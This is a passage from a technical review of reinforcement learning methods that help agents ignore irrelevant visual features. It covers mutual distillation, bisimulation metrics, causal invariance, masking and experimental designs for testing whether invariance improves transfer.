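The correction also depends on which pictures the penalty covers. On A's pictures, the coin and the colour favour the same action, so the policies agree. A can learn from disagreements on B's pictures only if the penalty there also changes A's weights. Xie and colleagues minimise the two losses together in their pseudocode, which allows this, but they do not specify whose pictures enter each penalty or whether gradients flow through both policies. If each agent used only its own pictures and treated its peer as a fixed target, A would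 never encounter a disagreement, and the penalty would pull B towards A's shortcut.

### When both policies learn the same shortcut

In the last two columns of the table, both agents see the same spurious correlation. All three rows then have the same return and no penalty, so the algorithm does not favor the coin. Xie and colleagues compare mutual distillation to scientific peer review and concede that everyone could be wrong, as when most people believed that the Sun circles the Earth.

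This case matters in practice because both of their agents train on the same levels. The agents take different paths through them, so their data differ somewhat, but a correlation that holds throughout the levels will appear in both data sets.

Starting the two policies from different weights does not remove the problem. In the earlier control example, the agent observes (s, θs), and any weights with k_1 + k_2 = 1 give zero cost in training. Gradient descent changes both weights equally, so it preserves the difference between them. An agent that starts from (0.3, −0.3) ends at (0.8, 0.2), and one that starts from (−0.1, 0.1) ends at (0.4, 0.6). Both agents choose the action −s in training, but in the new rendering their costs are 0.08s² and 0.72s². A penalty on disagreement in the training rendering depends only on each agent's k_1 + k_2, so no value of α would have helped.

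Agents trained to agree can also create a correlation that both rely on. In Frozen T-Maze, suppose A takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one, while B does the reverse. At the end of the upper path, A heads for the green goal and B for the purple one. They would agree if both remembered the signal, but they can also agree by taking the same route as each other after each signal, and then both can forget the signal.

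### Results on Procgen

Xie and colleagues tested mutual distillation on all 16 Procgen games at the hard setting. They trained agents on 500 levels for 50 million steps, with three runs per game and α = 1. On the full distribution of levels, mutual distillation improved on PPO across the games, most clearly in bigfish, dodgeball and fruitbot.

Two agents have twice the weights of one and collect twice as much data per update. To test whether this explained the gain, the researchers doubled the PPO agent's network size, batch size and number of interactions. They ran this control in bigfish, dodgeball, fruitbot and starpilot, and the larger agent still did worse on unseen levels than the pair trained with mutual distillation. In fruitbot, it did nearly as well as the pair on the training levels but much worse on unseen ones.

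A further experiment froze each method's trained encoder and trained a new policy on top of it for a million steps. The table gives the returns on unseen levels in two of the four games.

| Game | With the PPO encoder | With the mutual-distillation encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 0.19 | 22.67 |
| Fruitbot | −0.39 | 11.22 |

These differences show that the mutual-distillation encoder was far more useful to a new policy, but not that this was because it ignored distractors. An encoder that reacts to the background may still encode where the fish and fruit are, so a new policy could at least learn the training levels. Returns near zero could mean that the PPO encoder had lost information about the game itself, or that training the new policy failed. The new policies' returns on the training levels would help distinguish these cases. If those were also near zero, poor transfer would not be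 the encoder's main problem.

Xie and colleagues also added mutual distillation to Simple Policy Optimization, an alternative to PPO, and report that it significantly improved returns on unseen levels. They tested this combination in bigfish, dodgeball, fruitbot and starpilot, with three training runs per game.

The measured changes in robustness do not closely match the gains in return. Under random convolutions, mutual distillation lowered the mean KL divergence in 15 of the 16 games, with the smallest proportional drop in bigfish, from 6.08 to 3.87. In dodgeball, the divergence rose from 0.17 to 1.14, although the return on unseen levels clearly improved. PPO's divergence in dodgeball may have been low because its policy was nearly random, which would also explain why a better policy had a higher divergence.

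### Peers that train in different domains

Four years earlier, *Robust Domain Randomised Reinforcement Learning through Peer-to-Peer Distillation* (Zhao and Hospedales, 2021) had used a similar penalty in a setting that guarantees that the agents' data differ. At every iteration, its algorithm, P2PDRL, gives each agent a new, randomly chosen version of the environment, called a domain. Each agent learns from its own domain with PPO, and a KL penalty on the states it visits keeps its policy close to those of its peers. The agents start from identical weights, so they differ only because of their experience.

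The domains differed in physics, not appearance. Five simulated robots, including a two-legged walker and a humanoid, had to move under varying wind, gravity, friction, body mass and starting positions. At the widest setting, gravity varied by up to 25% and mass by up to 50% in either direction. Such changes can alter which action is best, so the experiment does not test invariance to irrelevant features. For example, if strong wind requires the robot to lean, two agents that always act alike in the same posture may both choose the wrong action in one of the domains.

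The agents trained on a narrow range of domains, with eight training runs per method. P2PDRL's training returns matched or slightly exceeded those of four competing methods, and it generally outperformed them in new domains. Zhao and Hospedales also widened the training range for the walker and a four-legged robot. PPO's return in a fixed test domain dropped quickly once the range passed about half its maximum, while P2PDRL's stayed stable over much wider ranges.

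P2PDRL's penalty weight plays the same role as α. A weight of zero would leave the agents independent, and a very large one would make agreement more important than reward. The researchers tried 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 and got the best results with 1, the value Xie and colleagues also used.

Other work has varied what the learners share. Mohamed, Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained several encoders to match each other's representations instead of each other's actions (*Learning Robust Representations for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*). The learned representations transferred well across many Atari tasks compared with training from scratch. Liu, Ram and colleagues introduced a framework in which different language models exchange experience during reinforcement learning while keeping separate weights and objectives (*Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous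 Language Models*, May 2026). Both projects extend the idea of learning from peers, but neither replicates the Procgen results.

### Other explanations for the gains

The doubled PPO agent is good evidence against more data as the explanation, but does not rule it out. Doubling both the batch size and the total interactions leaves the number of batches at about 3,050, and a single agent might use the extra data better with the original batch size and twice as many batches. P2PDRL has a cleaner control, because every method used 4,096 steps per iteration, summed over its agents. When Zhao and Hospedales kept this total fixed on the four-legged robot, four agents were not necessarily better than two, because each had too little data of its own.

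**Smoother policies.** Mutual distillation could help by preventing overconfident actions. If one policy goes left with probability 0.95 and its peer with 0.05, a compromise near 0.5 removes the penalty for disagreeing. Zhao and Hospedales tested this explanation on the walker by training PPO with 11 different strengths of entropy bonus, a reward for random behaviour. P2PDRL achieved a higher test return with relatively low entropy, so extra randomness does not explain its gain on the walker. In a second control, replacing the peer with the agent's own earlier policy did clearly worse than P2PDRL on the humanoid, which suggests that slower updates do not explain the gain either. Both controls used changes in physics, so the same tests on Procgen would be more relevant to renderings.

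Training with a peer may help by making optimisation easier. Zhao and Hospedales found that P2PDRL's gradients varied less between small batches than PPO's did. On Procgen, Xie and colleagues trained for 50 million steps, a quarter of the 200 million that the benchmark's creators used, so a method that learns faster has an advantage. The Fruitbot results are the best evidence against this explanation, because the enlarged PPO agent had nearly the same training return as the pair but a much lower return on unseen levels.

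Distillation can also help without a second policy that behaves differently. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that a new network, trained only to imitate the action probabilities of a single PPO agent that had finished training on Procgen, had a generalisation gap no larger than that agent's, and often a much better test score. The paper attributes this to fixed targets and the absence of the value-learning updates that can disturb a network's features. A related thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), describes most of the reductions in the gap as slight, with the game maze as an exception.

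This explanation only partly applies to mutual distillation, because each agent's peer keeps changing and both agents still learn from reward. But it shows that imitation can improve generalisation even when the student trains only on the teacher's data and the teacher has learned nothing that contradicts its shortcuts.

### An experiment to separate these explanations

A version of the coin game with fixed layouts could test whether agreement itself reduces reactions to the background. Both agents would draw their data from the same distribution. In one condition, colour would predict the coin's position in every training picture, and in the other, in 95% of them. The experiment would compare mutual distillation with three controls:

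- two agents with α = 0, which share nothing;
- one agent that receives all the data the pair collects, with the number of updates tuned separately;
- one agent with an entropy bonus chosen to match the pair's average entropy.

The comparison should use checkpoints with equal training returns, so that faster learning does not count as better transfer. The experimenters would measure each agent's return under the reversed pairing and the total variation distance between its action distributions when only the background changes.

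If peers correct each other's shortcuts, mutual distillation should lower this TV and raise the reversed-pairing return in the 95% condition by more than any control does. In the 100% condition, neither agent's data contains evidence against relying on the colour, so a similar gain there would suggest that training together has some other effect. If the single agent with all the data did equally well in the 95% condition, the pair's advantage would come from more counterexamples, and the agreement penalty would be unnecessary.

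## Learning representations that leave distractors out

Mutual distillation compares action probabilities, at the output end of the network. Another approach is to make the encoder drop the distractor, so that the policy never receives it. Let φ be the encoder, and suppose that φ(f(s)) = φ(g(s)) for every state s and every pair of renderings. For any policy that sees only the encoder's output,

μ_f(a|s) = π(a|φ(f(s))) = π(a|φ(g(s))) = μ_g(a|s),

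so R = 0.

A policy can be invariant even if its encoder is not, because it can ignore the parts of the representation that react to the background. The advantage of an invariant encoder is that any policy later trained on it will also be invariant. However, an encoder that gives the same output for every observation is invariant too, so a useful method must have some way to determine what the task requires.

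### A distance based on consequences

Bisimulation, the exact test of irrelevance from earlier, gives only a yes or no answer. If two states' rewards differ by a millionth, they are not bisimilar. A bisimulation metric turns the answer into a distance. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, use this form, which comes from work by Ferns and colleagues:

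d(s_i, s_j) = max over a of [(1 − c)|r(s_i, a) − r(s_j, a)| + c W(P(·|s_i, a), P(·|s_j, a))].

The number c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. Because the formula defines d in terms of itself, one can solve it by starting with a distance of 0 for every pair of states and applying the formula repeatedly until the distances stop changing.

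For example, suppose an agent in a corridor is far from a coin, near it, or finished. Moving forward takes it from far to near with no reward, and from near to finished with a reward of 1. Waiting earns no reward and leaves the agent where it is, and neither action has any effect after the finish. The background is either red or cyan and stays the same for the whole episode. With c = ½, two passes are enough.

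| Pair | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Near and finished | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Far and near | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Far and finished | 0 | 0.25 |
| Near on red and near on cyan | 0 | 0 |

The far and finished states seem identical after one pass because neither offers an immediate reward. The second pass separates them because far leads to near. The two renderings of near stay at distance 0 because each action earns the same reward in both and leads to next states that differ only in colour.

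*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* proves by induction that all renderings of a state are at distance 0 in every exogenous block MDP whose reward does not depend on the distractor. Suppose this is true after n passes. In the next pass, the reward term is 0 because the rewards are equal. The Wasserstein term is also 0 because each possible next picture from one rendering can be matched with a picture of the same next state from the other, and these pairs are at distance 0 by assumption.

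If c is at least γ, the metric also bounds the difference between two states' optimal values by d/(1 − c). In the corridor with γ = ½, near and finished have optimal values of 1 and 0, so their difference equals the bound of 1.

### What changes when the metric follows the policy

The maximum over actions is hard to compute when actions are continuous, and it counts actions that no sensible policy would take. Practical methods therefore average over the current policy's actions:

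d_π(s_i, s_j) = |r_i − r_j| + γW(P_i, P_j),

where r_i and P_i are the expected reward and the next-state distribution when the agent follows π from s_i. As *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* shows, two renderings of one state are then certain to be at distance 0 only if the policy already ignores the distractor.

Suppose the corridor agent moves forward on red and waits on cyan. From the near state, it earns 1 on red and 0 on cyan, so the distance between those two observations is 1. It earns 0 forever from both the near state on cyan and the finished state, so the distance between them is 0. An encoder that matched these distances would separate two images of the same state and merge two states that need different values, which would reinforce the policy's reaction to colour. Even an optimal policy can cause the encoder to separate images of the same state, if it takes different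 but equally good actions on the two backgrounds and their rewards arrive at different times.

### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues used the policy-dependent metric to train an image encoder in an algorithm called Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). Each update has four steps.

1. Draw a batch of stored steps and pair each one with another step from the same batch, chosen at random.
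2. Train the policy and value function with SAC. The value loss also updates the encoder.
3. Train the encoder to lower (‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γW₂)². The first term is the distance between the two representations, and W₂ is the Wasserstein distance between the predicted distributions of the next representations.
4. Train the dynamics model that makes those predictions.

The dynamics model outputs Gaussian distributions because W₂ then has a simple formula. At γ = 0.99, a reward difference of 0.5 and a W₂ of 2 give a target distance of 0.5 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.48. If the two representations are 3 apart, the loss is (3 − 2.48)² ≈ 0.27.

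Because the pairs are arbitrary, training does not require two renderings of the same state. But the loss constrains the encoder only on images the agent has seen. If the background never changes during training, the loss does not determine how the encoder will represent an image with a new background.

SLAC, which learns by reconstructing images, generally did best on plain backgrounds, but DBC did substantially better than the other methods when natural videos played behind the robot. DBC also transferred to natural videos after training with coloured circles drifting across the background. In a simulated highway drive, DBC covered 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for SAC and 107 for DeepMDP, which trains its encoder to predict rewards and the next representation. This comparison used three training runs, and DBC's crashes were more severe than DeepMDP's.

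DBC may discard information that a later task needs. An encoder trained on walking also worked for standing and running, which depend on the same information about the body. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues expect this encoder to fail when the task is picking up objects, because objects never affected the walking reward.

### Collapsing and exploding representations

*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) explains why DBC has trouble when rewards are rare. The distance d_π is at most the largest difference in expected reward between any two states, divided by 1 − γ. Before the agent finds any reward, this difference is 0, so the loss pulls all representations towards a single point. In the corridor, an agent that always waits would learn the same representation for the states far, near and finished. Its policy would then get the same input everywhere,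 which makes the coin harder to find. The original metric avoids this collapse because it compares the results of moving forward, whether or not the agent does so.

Representations can also grow without limit, because the target distance depends on a learned dynamics model. With γ = 0.99, if the model predicts next representations 1.1 times as far apart as the current ones, the target grows by about 9% each round.

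Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong limit the length of each representation to half the largest distance possible under the true metric. This limit is 50 for rewards between 0 and 1 at γ = 0.99. They guard against collapse by adding a bonus reward where the dynamics model predicts badly and by training a network to recover the action from two consecutive representations.

The tests of these changes used CartPole with the rewarded range of pole angles cut to 1% of its usual width. DBC struggled even without distractors. SAC solved the task without distractors but failed when irrelevant noise made up two thirds of the input, while the modified method, with both the length limit and the bonus, still solved it. In a swing-up task with rare rewards and video backgrounds, DBC learned nothing, and the modified method began to learn earlier than SAC.

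Both additions can preserve the wrong information. The bonus rewards anything unpredictable, which may include a noisy background that the encoder has not yet removed. Training the encoder to recover the action favours things the agent moves, including the agent's shadow, and does not train it to keep a goal that the agent cannot move.

*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) counters collapse by using predicted rewards instead of observed ones. Its proof that the distances cannot all be 0 assumes that the predictor's errors vary. These errors keep distances above 0, but they may separate two renderings of the same state as easily as two different states.

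Bertran, Talbott and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation*, define a version of the bisimulation metric that can be estimated without bias when states and actions are continuous. It improved results on the Distracting Control Suite, even when combined with data augmentation. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) trains a bisimulation encoder inside a world model and plans in the encoder's representation space.

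### How much the metric contributes

*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* compared five metric-based methods with SAC and DeepMDP across 370 combinations of task and noise. DBC did worst overall. SAC and DeepMDP, which use no metric, were competitive. RAP did best on most image tasks, but its published settings nearly disable the metric.

To isolate the metric's effect, the study trained a separate encoder with the metric loss alone, on data that a SAC agent collected. It scored each encoder by its denoising factor,

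(N − P)/(N + P),

where P is the average distance between representations of the same state under different noise, and N is the average distance between representations of randomly chosen observations. An encoder that removes all the noise scores 1, and one for which new noise matters as much as a new observation scores 0.

The metric loss removed some noise, but less than a loss for predicting the next representation did. Adding the metric loss to the prediction loss generally did not improve results further. Layer normalisation, which rescales each representation to a standard mean and spread, had a large effect. In a hard finger-turning task, it raised DeepMDP's return from 168 to 926, about the same as the return of the best metric-based method.

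These isolated tests used six tasks with numerical observations, so the metric might contribute more with images. The image experiments give other reasons for caution, because greyscale video backgrounds, which most earlier papers on these metrics used, were barely harder for SAC and DeepMDP than plain ones. All seven methods also did badly when they were trained with one fixed photograph as the background and tested with another, as one would expect if the encoder learns to ignore only what varies in its training data.

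### Variational bisimulation

In November 2026, Freed and colleagues introduced VIBES, which aims for bisimulation without computing a distance. It replaces the part of the Dreamer algorithm that learns a world model. Dreamer's representation has to contain enough information to redraw each picture, including the background. VIBES drops this requirement and uses four networks instead:

- an encoder that turns the history of pictures and actions into a representation z_t;
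- a dynamics model that predicts z_t from z_{t−1} and the last action;
- a reward model that predicts the reward from z_t and the action;
- an adversary that predicts z_t from the full history.

Training raises the sum over time steps of

log p_dynamics(z_t) − log p_adversary(z_t) + log p_reward(r_t),

while the adversary learns to predict as well as it can. The first two terms penalise a representation that has forgotten something useful. Suppose the agent sees a coin on the left before a pillar hides it. If z_{t−1} does not record the side, the dynamics model can give each side only a probability of ½ when the coin reappears. The adversary has the full history and gives the correct side a probability near 1. The two terms then add up to about ln ½, or −0.69. If z_{t−1} records the side, they add up to 0.

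A background that the encoder has dropped adds no penalty, because neither network has to predict it. However, an encoder that keeps the entire history also avoids the penalty, as Freed and colleagues acknowledge. The representation's limited capacity is instead what pushes the encoder to drop distractors. The capacity is limited because the representation's mean always has length 1 and the encoder adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The theory does not guarantee that the encoder will use this capacity for the right information.

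Freed and colleagues tested the method on six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, with background videos that the agents had not seen in training. The table gives returns after 500,000 steps. HRSSM is another bisimulation-based method. CoRe dates from 2021, and its scores come from an earlier paper. The last column gives the average over all tasks except Reacher, in which an arm must touch a randomly placed goal.

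| Method | All six tasks | Reacher | Other five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 930 | 655 |
| VIBES without the adversarial term | 606 | 925 | 542 |
| VIBES with reconstruction instead | 417 | 360 | 428 |
| HRSSM | 599 | 598 | 599 |
| CoRe | 586 | 340 | 635 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 332 | 266 |
| DBC | 68 | 89 | 64 |

Much of VIBES's lead comes from Reacher, and without that task it is only 20 points ahead of CoRe. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods focus on what the agent's actions change and so neglect the goal, which the actions never move. The adversarial term adds 95 points on average but almost nothing in Reacher. Reconstruction scored higher than the full method in one task, walking (639 against 574).

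Experiments on two simulated robot-arm tasks, with photographs of real rooms as backgrounds, show that an agent can do well without an invariant encoder. In the cube-lifting task, 41% of an image's nearest neighbours in DreamerV3's encoding shared its background, compared with 8% for VIBES and about 1% expected by chance. Yet DreamerV3 scored 607 and VIBES 562, and the difference was not statistically significant. VIBES used less than a third as many learned parameters as DreamerV3. The backgrounds came from a pool of 88 rooms, so this result does not show how either agent would do in an unfamiliar room.

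### Keeping features with a stable relation to reward

Causal methods use differences between training environments to identify distractors. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, the 2020 paper that is the source of the rule on shared observations, uses a test from statistics to find sets of variables that predict the reward in the same way in every environment. It then keeps the variables common to all of these sets.

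In this example, the coin game has two training environments, A and B. The coin is on the right in 50% of episodes in A and 70% in B. The background colour matches the usual pairing 95% of the time in A and 80% in B. The table shows the probability that moving right earns the reward.

| Known fact | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| The background is red | 0.95 | 0.90 |
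| The coin is on the right | 1 | 1 |

Only predictions that use the coin's side are the same in both environments, so the sets that pass are the coin alone and the coin with the colour. The coin is the only variable in both sets. To capture delayed effects, the method then searches for the variables that predict the coin's side, and continues back through the chain of causes. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues connect this to bisimulation, whose groups of equivalent states correspond to the same set of causes.

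The test needs environments in which the relationship between colour and the coin's position differs. If the coin were on the right with probability 0.95 given red and 0.05 given cyan in both A and B, colour alone would also pass. No variable would then belong to every passing set, so the method would discard the coin as well as the colour.

For images, which do not come as a list of meaningful variables, the paper trains one encoder for all environments and penalises it when a classifier can tell from the representation which environment an image came from. The penalty can also remove relevant information. In the example above, the coin is on the right more often in B, so which side it is on helps the classifier, and the penalty favours hiding it. In the camera-angle test described earlier, the method slowed the growth of error in a new view but did not stop it.

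Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) apply a similar principle to actions in *Invariant Policy Optimization*. They look for a representation that lets a single rule for choosing actions be optimal in every training environment. Their algorithm transferred better than standard policy-gradient training in linear-quadratic control, grid worlds and a robot door-opening task.

The best rule for choosing actions from a cue can stay the same even when the cue's reliability changes. In the table, "right on red, left on cyan" is the best colour-based rule in both A and B, so colour passes this test although it failed the first one. A rule based on the coin still earns a higher return, but that advantage could disappear if the coin were hard to see.

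### Masks, depth and segmentation

Some methods remove distractors from the image. SGQN trains with saliency maps to exclude pixels that have little influence on the estimated value. As with SCPL's masks, this assumes that the value function already uses the right pixels. MaDi learns a mask for each image from the value loss alone, but it has no protection against a distractor that predicts reward throughout training. ViSaRL uses saliency maps based on human judgement, which can exclude such a distractor but require human labelling.

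DeGuV (2025), a method for robot arms, computes its mask from a depth image. A poster or a video on a flat wall changes the colours the camera records but not the distances, so the mask is unaffected. DeGuV outperformed earlier methods on robot tasks from RL-ViGen and transferred from simulation to a real arm. It relies on relevant things having a distinctive shape or position. A red target painted on a table is at the same depth as the surface around it, so the mask may remove it. The mask also doesn't filter out changes in the colour of the objects it keeps.

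Segmentation divides an image into objects so that the agent can delete everything except the robot and the things it handles. Someone must specify which objects matter, and a segmentation error may delete one of them. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* points out that a policy can still overfit to the colours, textures and lighting of the remaining objects.

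### Pretrained encoders and T2RD

An agent can also use features learned from other data. PIE-G uses an encoder trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Because the photographs are varied, the features depend less on the training scene. However, learning to recognise objects does not require an encoder to ignore the background, and the encoder may lose small differences in position that matter for control.

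T2RD, published in July 2026, splits the representation of a picture into content, μ, and style, ε, and gives only the content to the policy. It creates an altered version of each training picture and uses three losses:

1. The content of the original and altered pictures should match.
2. A decoder should recover the original picture's features from the altered picture's content and the original's style. If the content still carried the altered colours, they would conflict with the original style.
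3. The altered picture's content and the action should predict the content of the original next picture.

The third loss is meant to remove task-irrelevant content, such as the agent's shadow. But a shadow moves predictably with the agent, so the loss provides little incentive to remove it. T2RD's theoretical guarantee also assumes that the learned distances are already close to the bisimulation metric.

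The table averages the T2RD paper's results over five tasks in the DMControl Generalization Benchmark.

| Method | New colours | Easy videos | Hard videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ (small shifts only) | 603 | 578 | 129 |
| SVEA (altered pictures) | 889 | 848 | 470 |
| PIE-G (pretrained encoder) | 896 | 835 | 680 |
| SGQN (saliency) | 845 | 897 | 748 |
| T2RD (content and style) | 924 | 900 | 703 |

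T2RD had the best score in nine of the fifteen combinations of task and setting, but its average on hard videos was lower than SGQN's. It scored 725 to SGQN's 544 in swinging up a pole, but 444 to SGQN's 739 in walking. Pretrained features helped most on hard videos, where PIE-G scored 210 points more than SVEA. Visarl has scores for only some tasks. It averaged 870 on the four tasks with reported scores for new colours, compared with 878 for SVEA, so human saliency gave no clear advantage there.

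### Down-weighting inputs

A robot may receive a list of sensor readings instead of images, and some of those readings may never matter. *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces* (Senapati and Hanna, 2026) multiplies each input x_i by a learned weight between 0 and 1. The weights all start at ½, do not depend on the current state, and are trained only with the ordinary reinforcement learning loss.

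The experiments used 12 simulated control tasks with 40 added distractors. Half of the distractors were random noise, and the other half were fixed linear functions of the agent's action. The distractors lowered the performance of SAC, PPO and TD3. The learned weights recovered much of the lost performance, bringing the average closer to that of agents that received only the relevant inputs. The weights did better than MaDi with SAC and about as well with TD3. They had to be trained on either the policy's loss or the value function's loss, because using both at once reduced returns almost to zero.

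Senapati and Hanna use a regression problem to show why distractors can slow learning even with unlimited data. The target is mX + c, and the model also receives a distractor D, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Because D averages ½, it can partly stand in for the constant c. If the weights start at zero, the first update increases D's weight half as much as the constant's. Both weights eventually reach their correct values, but the update equations imply that the slowest part of the error shrinks about 15 times more slowly than it would without D. Subtracting D's average would remove the interaction in this example, so simpler preprocessing might provide part of the benefit of learning a representation that leaves D out.

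The method assumes that the same inputs are irrelevant at every step, which is rarely true of pixels. A fixed weight also cannot suppress a sensor in one situation and let it through in another. In an easy reaching task, nearly all the weights approached 0 or 1, but in a harder swimming task they remained in between. A low weight does not ensure invariance either. If an input is weighted by 0.1, the next layer can multiply it by 10 and restore its full effect.

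## Testing whether invariance improves transfer

Many of the methods described so far raise return in unseen renderings, but greater invariance may not be the reason, because a method can also help the agent learn the task better or recover from its mistakes. The table gives invented results for a baseline and three other agents. Divergence here is the average TV between a policy's action distributions in the training rendering and in the new ones.

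| Agent | Training return | Return in new renderings | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 800 | 500 | 0.30 |
| A | 900 | 600 | 0.30 |
| B | 800 | 700 | 0.30 |
| C | 800 | 700 | 0.10 |

Agents A, B and C all transfer better than the baseline. Agent A scores higher in every rendering but still loses 300 points in a new one. Agent B's policy changes as much as the baseline's in new renderings, but it loses fewer points, perhaps because it recovers from wrong actions or because its policy changes mostly in states where the choice of action matters little. Only agent C's results suggest that invariance improved transfer, although whatever lowered its divergence may also have changed something else that affects transfer.

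### A design that can answer both questions

1. Keep the dynamics, layouts and starting states fixed, and vary only the rendering. Set aside some renderings that nobody uses for training or for choosing settings, including at least one whole kind of change, such as lighting.
2. Train several versions of one algorithm that differ only in the weight of the consistency loss, with zero as one of the weights. Every version should see the same altered pictures, so that the weight changes how strongly the outputs must agree and not how varied the training data are.
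3. Train about ten networks per version. If returns vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 100, the difference between two versions has a 95% margin of about ±146 with five runs each and ±94 with ten.
4. Draw one shared set of saved states in all the held-out renderings and record each network's divergence. Repeat this on states that the network itself reaches in the new renderings.
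5. Record each network's return in every rendering, and compare networks at checkpoints with equal training returns and similar entropy.

Each trained network has one divergence and one drop in return. If invariance improves transfer, networks with a lower divergence should have a smaller drop, both across penalty weights and among networks trained with the same weight.

A further test can show whether the policy's reactions to a new rendering cause the loss in return. The tester runs the policy in the new rendering but substitutes the training rendering in the 5% of states where the policy's divergence is highest. If the return recovers, and substituting the training rendering in a random 5% of states does not help, the reactions in the high-divergence states caused much of the loss. This test requires a simulator that can render each state both ways.

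None of the studies below follows the whole design, but several come close to parts of it.

### Why training return has to be equal

Sun and colleagues tested SCPL on three simulated robot-arm tasks, which were reaching a mark, pushing a box and putting a peg in a box. The table lists average returns in the training scene and in scenes with complex images on the tabletop and background.

| Method | Training | Hard test | Drop |
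|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA | 65.7 | 46.7 | 19.0 |
| SGQN | 77.4 | 42.0 | 35.4 |
| SCPL | 82.6 | 65.1 | 17.5 |

SCPL led SVEA by 18.4 points in the hard test, but it also led by 16.9 in training, so most of its test lead reflects better performance in the training scene. SCPL led SGQN by only 5.2 points in training but by 23.1 in the hard test, so most of that test lead is explained by a smaller drop from training to test.

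The drop in performance from training to testing can also be misleading on its own. In the same paper's driving experiment, SVEA averaged a distance of 297 in training and 162 in new weather. This drop of 135 was the smallest among the four methods, but SVEA's distance in new weather was also the shortest. SCPL's average distance fell by 291 but was still more than twice SVEA's in new weather.

### Distances between representations and between actions

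The 2024 paper by Lyu and colleagues comes closest to the design. It compared six algorithms, three of which (DrQ, SVEA and PIE-G) appeared in earlier sections. Of the others, CURL trains its encoder with a contrastive loss, which makes the features of matching images more similar and those of other images less similar. SODA trains its encoder to give an image and its altered version similar features. PAD keeps adjusting its encoder after deployment.

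Each agent trained for 500,000 steps in a clean environment. The researchers then recorded runs of 1,000 steps there and redrew them with new colours or video backgrounds, so every altered picture showed the same state as its original. They measured how much the representation and the action changed, and averaged each measure over 100 episodes and five training runs. They report that the methods performed quite similarly in the training environments, so differences in training return are less likely to explain differences in transfer.

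On three tasks (walking, spinning an object with a finger, and swinging up a pole), DrQ, CURL and PAD generally had larger distances than SODA, SVEA and PIE-G, which also transfer better. If distance were unrelated to transfer, the three better methods would have the three smallest distances one time in 20. Coincidence is therefore unlikely, but the better methods also all learn from varied images. SODA and SVEA train on strongly altered images, and PIE-G's encoder was trained on a large collection of photographs. This variety could reduce the distances and also improve transfer in some other way.

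The two measures gave different results in a fourth task, in which the walker only has to stand. With new colours or hard videos, DrQ's representation changed less than those of SVEA and PIE-G, but its actions changed more and it transferred worse. With easy videos, DrQ's representation and actions both changed less than SVEA's, and its return was higher, at 873 against 795. Between DrQ and SVEA, the method with the smaller distance between actions therefore transferred better in all three settings, while the method with the smaller distance between representations did so only with easy videos.

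Lyu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how sharply each policy's actions change with its representation. In walking runs with altered backgrounds, the largest ratio of squared action change to squared representation change was 24 for DrQ and 7.8 for PIE-G. They compared different moments of a run, so the ratio also includes appropriate responses to changes in the state. The ratio also depends on the encoder's scale. Doubling every number in a representation and halving the weights applied to it leaves the actions unchanged but divides the ratio by four.

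For these reasons, the distance between actions is the better measure for comparing algorithms, as Lyu and colleagues suggest. But they average this distance over runs in the clean environment, so the results can miss rare reactions and states that the agent reaches only after a mistake.

### What SCPL's comparison can show

Sun and colleagues plotted the KL divergence between action distributions in the training and test environments for several methods. SCPL had the lowest divergence, while SVEA and SGQN had high divergence. SCPL also had the highest return with hard video backgrounds.

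This agreement is weak evidence because it covers only three methods. A random ranking would put SCPL lowest one time in three and match the order of the returns one time in six. SCPL also trains directly against this kind of divergence, so a low value mainly confirms that the penalty still works on unseen backgrounds. SCPL also differs from the other methods in its masks and prediction losses, and the plot cannot separate their effects. Adding more tasks would not solve this, because the methods would differ in the same ways on every task.

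A more direct test in the same paper adds only the policy penalty to SAC. The average return rose from 145 to 275 with hard videos and from 411 to 561 with new colours, but the effect varied by task. With hard videos, the return rose by 422 points for standing and by 28 for walking. With new colours, the return for walking fell from 255 to 165. This version uses the altered pictures only in the penalty, so the result shows that such a penalty can improve transfer. It does not separate the effect of agreement from that of seeing varied pictures. Measuring the divergence in each task would show whether it fell most where the return rose most.

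Sun and colleagues took 20 body positions, drew each one on 40 hard video backgrounds and plotted the resulting actions with t-SNE. SCPL's actions formed separate groups for different body positions, while those of SVEA and SGQN overlapped. The same data could be used to measure how much the actions change with the background. Each body position has 780 pairs of backgrounds, so one could compute the mean, quantiles and maximum of the change over 15,600 comparisons.

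They also scored how well each value function's most influential pixels matched the task-relevant ones. SVEA had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.462, and SGQN had 0.463. Their returns with hard videos were 467 and 747, so the F1 score is a poor substitute for measuring the policy's behaviour.

Park and colleagues attribute VIGOR's transfer to consistent features rather than to the particular image change it trains on. They replaced the random overlays with random convolutions or with spectral masking, which removes part of an image's frequency content, and all three versions transferred well on three tasks. VIGOR also learned about as fast as TD-MPC2, the agent it builds on, so better training is unlikely to explain its lead. These results rule out some alternatives, but the evidence for consistency comes only from the ablations and a plot of predicted features. It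 lacks a measurement of how much the chosen actions changed.

### Robots that learn from demonstrations

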